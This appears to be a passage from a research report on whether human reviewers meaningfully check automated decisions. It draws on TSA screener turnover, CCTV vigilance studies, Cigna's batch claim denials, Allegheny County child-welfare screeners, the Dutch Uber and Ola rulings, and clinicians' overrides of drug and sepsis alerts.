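The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employs almost 50,000 officers who check documents, screen passengers and search baggage. In July 2023 it raised their pay by an average of $10,974, or 22 per cent, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2024), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. The work at the checkpoint stayed much the same, so the raise comes close to a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control change one condition but not the others.

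TSA's *One year later* (2024) reports officers' turnover of 17.1 per cent in 2022, 12.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.6 per cent in 2024 up to July. But Americans in general were also quitting less, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average quits rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*, which gives the share of employees who quit in an average month. The last column of the table shows what officers' turnover would have been if it had fallen by the same proportion as that share.

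| Year | Officers' turnover | US employees quitting per month | Officers' turnover if it had followed the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17.1 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 17.1 per cent |
| 2023 | 12.5 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 14.7 per cent |
| 2024 | 8.6 per cent (to July) | 2.1 per cent | 12.8 per cent |

By this comparison, about half of the fall would have happened without a pay rise, but the estimate is rough because TSA's figure also includes dismissals, retirements and deaths.

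The 2024 figure may also be too low. TSA didn't say whether it was an annual rate. Its figure for all employees in the same period was 7.8 per cent, but ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026) reports that 6,179 people left the agency in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, about 10 per cent of a workforce of roughly 61,000. If TSA understated officers' turnover to the same degree, the true rate was about 11 per cent, less than two points below the rate expected from the labour market alone.

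Much of the fall in turnover came before officers received the pay rise. Congress approved the funds in December 2022. Before the new rates took effect, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that, according to TSA's head, turnover had already fallen by nearly 50 per cent since the start of the fiscal year. In a survey also taken before the rise, 44 per cent of staff were satisfied with their pay, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Officers may well have stayed because they expected the rise, which would still be an effect of pay, but the timing also fits a cooling labour market.

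In the same period, according to GAO, TSA also hired more officers, raising the share of required posts filled from 92 to 96 per cent. It lengthened basic training from two weeks to three, and it had recently given officers stronger rights to appeal against discipline and to bargain collectively. It also cut from 143 to 54 the number of airports where it paid officers extra to stay, so some officers gained less than the average suggests. Because TSA raised pay everywhere at once, no group of airports can serve as a comparison.

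Better pay probably helped TSA keep its officers, but the official figures can't show by how much. TSA's press release *Transportation Security Administration Implements New Compensation Plan* (2023) says turnover had dropped 61 per cent since October 2022, while the agency's annual figures show a fall of about a quarter from 2022 to 2023. A deployer that wants to know whether a pay rise keeps reviewers in their posts should introduce it at some offices first.

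### Officers without pay

Two years later the agency's officers faced roughly the reverse situation, when they had to work without being paid on time during a 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025. About 1,110 of them left, over 25 per cent more than in the same months of 2024, Ha McNeill, the agency's acting head, testified to Congress (McNeill (2026), in *Oversight Hearing*). Many blamed missed pay cheques, financial hardship, stress and uncertainty.

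Officers went unpaid again from 14 February 2026. By 24 March about 460 more had left, according to *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps* (McNeill, 2026). The share of officers who missed work on a given day rose from 4 to 11 per cent.

These figures have confounders too. McNeill was asking Congress for money, which gave her a reason to stress pay. Federal employees in general quit more often in 2025 (0.8 per cent a month) than in 2024 (0.5 per cent), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Trump administration was also weakening the officers' bargaining rights, as Newhouse (2026) reports in *TSA took away its officers’ chairs. The union isn’t sitting quietly*.

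AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2026), from an association of airport executives, reports that McNeill told a hearing in April that officer turnover was nearing 25 per cent. That figure looks wrong, because her own counts imply much lower annual rates. The autumn departures amount to about 13 per cent a year, and the 460 departures in five and a half weeks to about 9 per cent. The 25 per cent may have been the increase in departures rather than the turnover rate.

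Departures rose by a quarter in the autumn, a small increase given that officers were working without pay until the shutdown ended. A union official in Idaho suggested a likely reason during the shutdown that began in February, saying that many more officers would have left if other jobs had been easier to find, and that some who stayed did not want to be there (Newsmax, *TSA Staffing Crisis Threatens Passenger Air Travel*, 2026). Absences nearly tripled during that second period without pay, so an employer that tracked only turnover would have missed most of the trouble.

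The agency also could not replace people quickly. McNeill put hiring and training at four to six months, longer than the three months of training assumed in the staffing calculation for the benefits agency.

### Ninety minutes in front of a CCTV screen

Watching closed-circuit television seems to be exactly the job that theories of vigilance warn about. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, 42 full-time operators watched a 90-minute video and reported four kinds of behaviour. The group as a whole showed no vigilance decrement, although the video lasted three times as long as the half-hour Bainbridge considered the limit for effective watching.

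The operators' detection rate may have held steady because street scenes are more interesting than a clock hand, because the operators knew that someone was testing them, or because the test lasted only 90 minutes, much less than a real shift. People who can't keep their attention on a screen may also soon leave the occupation. A sample of working operators would then contain mostly those who can, and an agency could not expect the same of its new recruits. A steady detection rate may also be a poor one. An operator who misses a third of all incidents from the first minute to the last shows no decrement.

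How much one person can watch is less certain. *Human Factors of CCTV* (2012), a literature review, found that most sources give 16 live images as the maximum, but that the number depends on task complexity and there was too little field evidence to generalise. In *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), researchers observed and interviewed 38 operators and 13 managers in 13 control rooms and found that badly configured technology, among other things, hampered the work. A limit on the number of screens would not have fixed that. An official who has to open three slow programs to compare one income figure has a similar problem, which a caseload limit would not reveal.

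### Limits on alarms and on hours

In a process plant, a single fault can set off alarms faster than anyone can read them. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Industry guidance therefore sets target alarm rates for each operator and addresses the minutes after a disturbance separately.

The average workload is not enough to judge whether staff can keep up, because cases can arrive in bursts. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to understand and respond to an alarm. Forty-eight alarms spread evenly over 24 hours would leave whoever was on duty with little to do. But if forty of them arrived within ten minutes, the operator would not reach the last one for more than an hour. A benefits agency creates the same problem for its reviewers when it releases a month's renewals on one morning, even if the monthly caseload looks reasonable.

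The guidance treats too many alarms as a defect in the alarm system, which engineers should fix by removing or combining alarms rather than expecting operators to read faster. The laws that require human review contain no similar provision, since they leave the flow of cases to the deployer. An agency whose officials must approve every refusal can't remove any of those cases from review, but it can spread them out.

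Air traffic control instead limits time at a position. Controllers commonly have to take a break after a fixed period, and someone else has to take over because the aircraft keep flying. If the limit is two hours, followed by a half-hour break, each controller is at a position for 80 per cent of her time on duty, so four positions need five people. Small units need more staff per position, and a single position needs two people because someone else has to cover the breaks.

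Such a limit would require more staff to monitor a live system. The staffing calculation gave seven people for one seat staffed around the clock. If the half-hour away is added to the breaks already in that figure, the seat needs nearly nine. If reviewers alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work, it needs fourteen, although the agency still benefits from that other work. The CCTV result suggests that experienced people may not need a limit as strict as half an hour.

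When an official working through a queue of files takes a break, her employer loses only the minutes she is away. The files can wait until she returns, so she doesn't need a substitute.

### How far the comparison holds

The table compares an airport screener and a plant operator with two reviewers: the benefits official and a bank employee who checks the loan refusals that a credit-scoring system proposes. The entries for the two reviewers and for the plant operator's pay describe typical posts and are not measurements.

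| | Airport screener | Plant operator | Benefits reviewer | Credit reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of errors | Real threats are very rare | Dangerous faults are rare, minor alarms common | Rare if the software is accurate | Rare if the software is accurate |
| Who sets the pace | The passenger queue | The plant | The reviewer, within a daily quota | The reviewer, within a deadline |
| Feedback on misses | Almost none outside tests | Often quick, through a shutdown or damage | Only if the applicant appeals or an auditor samples the file | Bad loans default; people wrongly refused go elsewhere |
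| Authority | Can stop and search a bag | Can act on the process directly | Can override any proposal | Can override, often up to a lending limit |
| Pay and status | Low | Skilled technical post | Caseworker or clerical grade | Clerical or junior professional grade |
| Legal blame | Discipline or dismissal by the agency | Inquiries and press after an accident | AI Act duties fall on the employer; personal liability depends on national law | AI Act duties fall on the bank; personal liability depends on national law |
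| Licensing | Certification by the agency | A licence in nuclear plants, usually employer training elsewhere | None under the AI Act | None under the AI Act |

Baggage screening is the closest match to reviewing automated decisions, mainly because the things both workers look for are rare and they seldom learn of the ones they miss. In the laboratory, people overlooked a larger share of weapons in luggage when weapons were rare, and there is no obvious reason why the same wouldn't happen with errors in files. A screener who stops a harmless bag finds out as soon as she opens it, but if she lets a knife through, nobody tells her unless it was one of the test images that screening agencies insert among the real ones.

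The credit reviewer finds out when she wrongly approves a loan, because it defaults and her manager notices, but not when she wrongly refuses a customer. Over the years she is likely to become stricter without learning that she was already too strict. The benefits official gets a little more correction because some applicants appeal, but she doesn't find out about wrongly refused applicants who give up.

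Formal appraisals don't necessarily fill the gap. TSA moved its officers to a pass-or-fail rating in 2020, and in fiscal 2022 four of 35,204 failed, according to GAO. At three of the five airports GAO visited, officers said performance discussions were limited, and in some cases a supervisor had just told them to sign the printed review. A benefits official rated "satisfactory" every year learns just as little about which refusals she should have overturned.

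GAO also analysed survey answers from 14,223 officers. Those who agreed that their supervisor gave them constructive suggestions scored 10.6 points higher on a 100-point engagement index, the strongest association in the analysis. Satisfaction with pay had no significant association once the auditors controlled for other answers. These results fit theories that feedback and support keep people involved in their work, but they partly reflect how the index is built, because it includes several questions about supervisors and none about pay. Only a third of officers responded to the survey.

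Human reviewers will probably have low status too, as security screeners do, but an employer can change that. TSA ranked 427th of 432 federal agencies and offices in a 2022 list of the best places to work. In March 2026 its officers' base pay began at $34,454, according to CBS News' *Dallas TSA officers struggle without pay as shutdown leads to departures nationwide*. If an agency grades its reviewers as clerks who confirm what the software has decided, it will compete for staff in much the same job market as TSA. It could instead make review a senior post for experienced caseworkers, who also have the best grounds for doubting a score.

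Jobs that involve continuous watching, like the vigilance experiments, are a poor guide to work on files because the official has more control over her pace. She can reread a page, ring the applicant or leave a difficult case until later, so limits on time at a position would do little for her. Her problem is more likely to be a quota that leaves no time for any of this. At forty seconds per file, she is nearly as machine-paced as the screener, so the evidence from screening applies better to her the less time she has for each file.

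Screeners and officials also differ in their authority. A screener who is in doubt can search the bag and settle the matter in a few minutes, delaying only one passenger. An official can override a refusal, but finding out whether to do so may take an hour and involve three other offices, which makes the right to override less useful.

### Why turnover can't separate the task from the terms

Turnover among airport screeners seems to depend heavily on something other than the task of looking for rare threats. According to Federal News Network, the inspector general of TSA's parent department found that nearly 11 per cent of full-time officers left in fiscal 2017, compared with nearly 27 per cent of part-time officers. Both groups screened passengers and bags, so the task itself can hardly explain a gap of that size. Part-timers may include more people who never meant to stay, or they may get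 the worst shifts.

This doesn't rule out the task itself as a problem, however. Good pay can keep people in work that wears them out, and so can a weak job market, even without good pay. Two offices might each lose 10 per cent of their reviewers a year, one because the work is exhausting despite good pay, and the other because the pay is bad despite pleasant work. Turnover figures alone wouldn't show that the two offices need different remedies.

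Early departures are just as hard to interpret. Government Executive's *One in Five TSA Screeners Quits Within Six Months* (2019) reported that about a fifth of the 9,600 screeners hired in fiscal 2017 left within six months, although TSA put the share at 16 per cent. Some may have found the work unbearable, while others may have been unable to find childcare for a shift that starts before dawn.

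Some conditions, such as overtime, involve both the terms of employment and the task itself. Overtime adds hours at the task, and it increases when colleagues leave. Officers at one airport told GAO that mandatory overtime led to burnout.

An agency's turnover rate can also understate losses from mandated review, because many reviewers will be existing staff who can transfer to other work. Suppose an agency has 100 reviewers, of whom ten resign in a year and twenty transfer to other departments. Counting only resignations, the agency's turnover is 10 per cent, but the review team has lost 30 per cent of its members.

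To isolate the effect of the task, an employer has to vary the task while keeping pay, hours and contract the same. The benefits agency could randomly assign new caseworkers either to spend most of the week checking the software's proposals or to do ordinary casework. Over two years it would count resignations, transfer requests and days of absence in both groups. If the reviewers left or asked to move more often, the agency would know that the checking itself was the cause, and that higher pay would compensate them for it without removing it.

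## Seconds per case and override rates in deployed review

Turnover figures can't show whether the reviewers who stay are checking anything. Decision logs are better evidence because they cover real decisions at the volume organisations actually handle. A typical log records who opened a case, when they opened and closed it, which button they pressed and whether the final decision differs from the software's proposal, though each of these entries can be misleading.

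### Reading a log

The time spent on a case is better evidence that an official didn't check it than that she did. If the benefits official closes a file after two seconds, she can't have read it on that screen, but if it stays open for six minutes, she may have read it or answered the phone. The log may also omit work done in other programs, so an official who studies the tenancy agreement in the document archive and then opens the case only to press "confirm" will appear to have spent two seconds on it.

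An average doesn't show how reviewers distribute their time. An official who averages 43 seconds per file may spend 43 seconds on every file, or she may spend five seconds on nine of every ten files and more than six minutes on the tenth. The second pattern could be sensible if she chose the right files. When someone approves fifty cases with one click, the average is the length of the session divided by fifty, which doesn't measure the time spent on any one case.

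A low or even moderate override rate is hard to interpret. In the staffing calculation, reviewers overturned 248 of 10,000 decisions and caught half of the software's 100 errors. Reviewers who overturned 248 decisions at random would have the same override rate, about 2.5 per cent, but would catch only two or three errors. Perfect reviewers would have a lower rate than either group, because they would overturn only the 100 errors.

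A short period without overrides means little. If the software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, an official who reviews 60 files a day and never makes a mistake would still override nothing on more than half of her days. Her chance of seeing no errors is about 5 per cent in a week of 300 files and negligible in a month. A manager who knows roughly how often the software errs can therefore treat a month without overrides as a warning sign.

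Override rates also understate how often reviewers disagree with the software. An official who doubts a proposed refusal may ask the applicant for a missing payslip. If the software then proposes a grant and she confirms it, her confirmation is recorded as agreement, even though her request changed the result.

The most informative figure is how much more often reviewers override wrong outputs than correct ones. To calculate it, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong, and a log alone rarely records this.

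### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known review time comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. At the six minutes per case assumed for the benefits agency, the same claims would have taken 30,000 hours, or about 125 doctors working full time over the two months.

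Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compares the treatment on a claim with a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepts that treatment. Cigna says it automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Mismatches go to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that signing fifty denials took ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each.

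Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give a different one. It said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial.

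Even by Cigna's account, the doctor saw much the same information the software had already compared. She could notice if the software had applied the wrong policy, but not if something in the patient's medical record justified the test. Nick van Terheyden claimed $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer who read his medical record found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

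Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. If people with good grounds appeal no more often than others, nobody will re-examine 19 out of 20 wrongful denials. A low number of successful appeals, like a low override rate, therefore does not show that most decisions were correct.

The documents ProPublica saw count denials, so they show how quickly doctors agreed with the software but not how often they disagreed. They also show why the reviews were so short. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, said reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had previously paid many cheap claims without reviewing them.

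In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated internally that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the former executives' estimate of the cost of an ordinary review. At that cost, Cigna would have lost money by reviewing these claims in the usual way.

Cigna had designed a process in which its doctors did not need to open the file. On this evidence, that design is enough to explain the 1.2 seconds per case, without assuming tiredness or automation bias.

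### What the lawsuit against Cigna has established

Six patients sued Cigna over PxDx in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The judge held that the plans' plain language does not allow an algorithm to make that decision, even if "a medical director pushes the button".

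He also considered California's rule that only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they can't even oversee the algorithm.

In these rulings, the judges decided what the law would mean if the patients' account were true, as they must assume at this stage of a case. The patients took the 1.2 seconds from ProPublica's article, and Cigna still denies the figure. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

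The judge did examine evidence on one point, whether Cigna had used PxDx on the patients' claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and that three of the six patients had never received one. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so they lost their legal claims about the use of PxDx. Patients in other lawsuits have the same difficulty, because the insurer holds the logs and they have only a letter. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claims, and it can be hard to prove otherwise.

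More evidence may come out before a trial. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, states that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that the court had scheduled trial for November 2027. Lawyers in this case and a similar one in Connecticut are sharing witnesses. No court has yet ruled on the 1.2-second figure, which comes from leaked documents and which Cigna disputes.

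### Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County

The Cigna documents contain review times but no data on overrides. The strongest evidence that reviewers can resist wrong outputs comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners at a child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. This evidence includes detailed data on overrides but none on review times.

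In August 2016 the county gave its screeners software that used a family's administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the software scored a child's risk of being removed from home at 18 or higher, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation. The screener then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which left parts of a family's history out of the calculation and made some of the scores shown to screeners too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the scores that should have appeared and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Researchers could not ethically have shown false scores to people deciding about real children, but the fault created a natural experiment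 by changing the score on the screen while the call and the underlying records stayed the same.

Screeners investigated 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory, so they overrode about a third of the labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory because of the fault.

The results were clearer for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations suggest that they chose well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that band. Screeners were also about as likely to investigate the cases that should have had a mandatory label when the displayed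 score was more than 12 points too low.

These screeners were not rubber-stamping, but they still followed more than half of the wrong mandatory labels. Some of the resulting investigations may have been justified anyway, because the score was only one reason to investigate and screeners sent about 45 per cent of all calls in the study for investigation.

The study also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have calculated, so the screeners were noticing faulty inputs. The results don't show whether they would notice that a correctly calculated score was wrong about a family. Faulty inputs may be easier to catch, since screeners could still look up the missing history in the county's records.

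### What made resistance possible

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success, based on their analysis and on conversations with county staff. Screeners knew what the caller had said and had time to look up the original records. They had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. The software also showed only a score, without reasons. A list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, but screeners might also have felt less need to open the records.

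The study did not vary any of these conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the software arrived would do as well. If Bainbridge is right about loss of practice, they would do worse. The data end only 17 months after the launch, when many of the screeners had probably worked without a score before. A county that replaced most of them over the next few years could lose this protection without changing the software or the rules.

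Green (2022) is much more pessimistic about human review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable and shift blame for the tools' errors onto front-line staff. Allegheny County is an exception to his conclusion about reliability, but its screeners had advantages that the benefits official lacks, above all the time to open the original records.

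Green proposes requiring public agencies to publish evidence, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can oversee it effectively. The Allegheny study is a good model for that evidence, although the county obtained it by accident and only after launch. The study was possible because the county had kept the scores that screeners saw and was open about the fault. The researchers could not have reconstructed the faulty scores afterwards. An agency that stores only the final decision, or recalculates scores when it updates its software, could not repeat the analysis.

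### When the software predicts

Override rates are especially hard to judge when software predicts what someone will do. A benefits official can often establish whether an applicant met the income limit. Spain's VioGén system, by contrast, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Suppose a police officer thinks her score is too low, raises it and arranges protection. If no attack follows, the override may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked.

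The same problem affects RisCanvi, which estimates the risks posed by prisoners in Catalonia, and the profiling that Polish job centres used to sort unemployed people. A prisoner who stays in custody because of an official's decision has no chance to show that he would not have reoffended, and a jobseeker's category can affect the help she gets and therefore her chance of finding work. With the UK Home Office tool that recommends immigration enforcement action, an official may also reject a recommendation because other cases are more urgent, even if she thinks the tool assessed this one correctly. For all four tools, the share of outputs that officials changed would be a poor measure of how well they checked them unless there were independent evidence of which outputs were wrong.

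### The Uber and Ola rulings

A Dutch court has dealt with cursory review by asking whether the company could show that the review was real. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud, and the drivers demanded information about how it had reached those decisions. Part of the dispute was whether the decisions were solely automated. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after the software flagged possible fraud.

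On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

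The summary's closing paragraph contradicts this, apparently by mistake, when it states that every case involved meaningful human intervention. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of barristers, reports that the court overturned the first-instance decision on this point, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* also records that the defence failed.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It also notes that the court found Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers. The finding about symbolic review therefore came from a dispute over access to information, and the court did not have to decide whether the drivers had committed fraud.

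The court ruled the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company. Its drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how the company allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator. Metikoš writes in an annotation of the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the two companies' algorithms. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

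Uber lost the Dutch case because it could not show that its reviewers had done anything substantial. In the Californian case, three patients lost part of their case because they could not show that PxDx had handled their claims. The cases involved different laws and stages of a lawsuit, but the Dutch approach gives companies a much stronger reason to keep good records. A deployer whose reviewers nearly always agree with accurate software would also need those records to show that the reviewers are not rubber-stamping.

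Like the SCHUFA judgment, these rulings set no minimum review time or override rate. The Amsterdam court looked for signs that the review could change the outcome, such as contact with the driver. This test is sensible for a decision that ends someone's livelihood, but it would be too demanding for every case in a large benefits office.

Some automated decisions may be too frequent for a person to review each one. In a collective claim brought in 2026, WIE International argues that Uber breaches the GDPR by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention. No court has ruled on the claim. If it succeeds, Uber would probably have to change how it makes these decisions, because it could hardly have a person check each ride before offering it to a driver.

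### Documented and inferred causes

The evidence from these cases supports a narrower set of causes for cursory review than quotas, fear of punishment or blind trust in the software.

| Case | Documented | Plausible but not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Monthly scorecards of how fast doctors cleared PxDx cases; batch signing without the patient's file, according to former employees | That slow doctors risked their pay or job; that doctors trusted the software too much |
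| Allegheny County | A supervisor's approval needed only to reject a mandatory label | That this rule prevented some correct overrides |
| Uber | No evidence that the risk team spoke to drivers before a final decision | That the team had too many cases or orders to work quickly |

The Cigna scorecards are the closest thing to a quota. A doctor who receives a monthly spreadsheet of her speed may well conclude that the company wants speed, but ProPublica did not report a target or a penalty for missing one. It also did not describe a scorecard that counted the wrongful denials a doctor had prevented.

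In Allegheny County, only screeners who disagreed with a mandatory label had extra work, because they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Screeners still overrode a third of the labels. The share of the highest-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the software to 71 per cent afterwards. The score and the approval rule were introduced together, so the increase may reflect better information, reluctance to ask a supervisor, or both.

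None of these cases provides figures on reviewers' health or turnover. In ProPublica's article, two former Cigna doctors thought the system unfair to patients, and one called the work "very frustrating". But a doctor who denied more than 63,000 claims in two months had been a medical director at the company for over 30 years. One long career proves little, but it suggests that an organisation may have no trouble keeping reviewers in a post where they check almost nothing.

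## Clinicians who answer automated alerts

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed their software's denials in batches. Doctors and nurses who treat patients, by contrast, tend to dismiss most automated warnings. They are only partly comparable to legally required reviewers, because laws on automated decisions did not create their role. But hospitals have logged their responses to millions of alerts over years of ordinary work, far more than any laboratory experiment could collect.

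The warnings come from clinical decision support, software that compares a patient's electronic record with rules or a statistical model. A drug alert appears when a doctor prescribes a medicine that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, and the doctor has to answer it. A reminder, for instance that a vaccination is due, usually appears when a clinician opens the record. A sepsis alert warns of a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software recalculates each patient's risk score, every 15 minutes in one widely used system, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold.

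Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and carry on. The log usually has a space for a reason, but clinicians often leave it blank. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted about 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals, more than three for every medicine ordered for an inpatient. Clinicians overrode 95 per cent of all alerts, and for 37.7 per cent the log contained no reason.

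Even a complete override record can mislead. One of the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding a drug alert is "will monitor", which doesn't show whether anyone monitored the patient.

### Override rates and sound overrides

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear during prescribing. Average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. Experts judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. This share also varied widely within single types of alert.

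| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95 per cent | 63–100 per cent |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96 per cent | 0–95 per cent |
| Dose | 82–97 per cent | 44–89 per cent |
| Medicines risky for older people | 2–87 per cent | 14–57 per cent |
| Dose for patients with weak kidneys | 74–97 per cent | 27–88 per cent |

In each study that measured agreement between its experts, they agreed closely. But each study used its own criteria, so part of the spread in results between studies may come from how strictly the experts judged, as well as from differences between the alerts and the hospitals.

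Clinicians who override 90 per cent of alerts may still be reading them, but they can wrongly dismiss many warnings even if most of their overrides are appropriate. If they override 90 of 100 alerts and 70 per cent of those overrides are appropriate, they have wrongly dismissed 27 warnings, almost three times as many as the ten they accepted.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes such errors in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts about drug interactions. Clinicians still overrode 60 per cent of the remaining alerts. Researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 158 of them inappropriate. In 34 of those cases, the drug combination raised the patient's risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous reaction. Clinicians who overrode fewer alerts may have done better.

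### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after receiving many, most of them unhelpful. This could happen in two ways. Under cognitive overload, a clinician has more information than she can sort in the time available, so she dismisses useful alerts along with useless ones. Under desensitisation, she responds less to an alert because she has seen it so often, even when she has time to read it. A hospital would reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts or simplifying the work, and desensitisation by redesigning or retiring old alerts.

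Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted about 19 per cent of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts.

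Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

The researchers tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders to see whether acceptance peaked early and then declined. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent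 over 36 weeks.

The results fit overload better than desensitisation, but fatigue may not explain the effect of repeats. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88 per cent of its repeats, compared with 52 per cent when they had accepted it at first. Clinicians who kept overriding a reminder may have had the same good reason each time. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were also more likely to accept reminders, which contradicts a simple overload theory. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take, explains this.

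Time pressure may still be harmful despite the finding on workload. A year's total of visits doesn't show how rushed a doctor was on a particular afternoon, and the researchers had no data on interruptions or time pressure. The finding on repeated alerts is more useful to the benefits agency. If its software raises the same query about an applicant every month after an official has resolved it, the official will probably learn to dismiss it, even with a modest caseload.

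### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The best-known test of the original version covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total, but only 843 of those flagged, or about 12 per cent, involved sepsis. It therefore caught 33 per cent of the sepsis cases.

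Staff had already begun treating many of the 843 patients, and for a busy nurse, an alert about a patient already under treatment is almost as unhelpful as a false one. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one such patient for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes, a method he considered imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Later tests of the original version gave mixed but often poor results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a positive predictive value of 7.6 per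 cent within six hours and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

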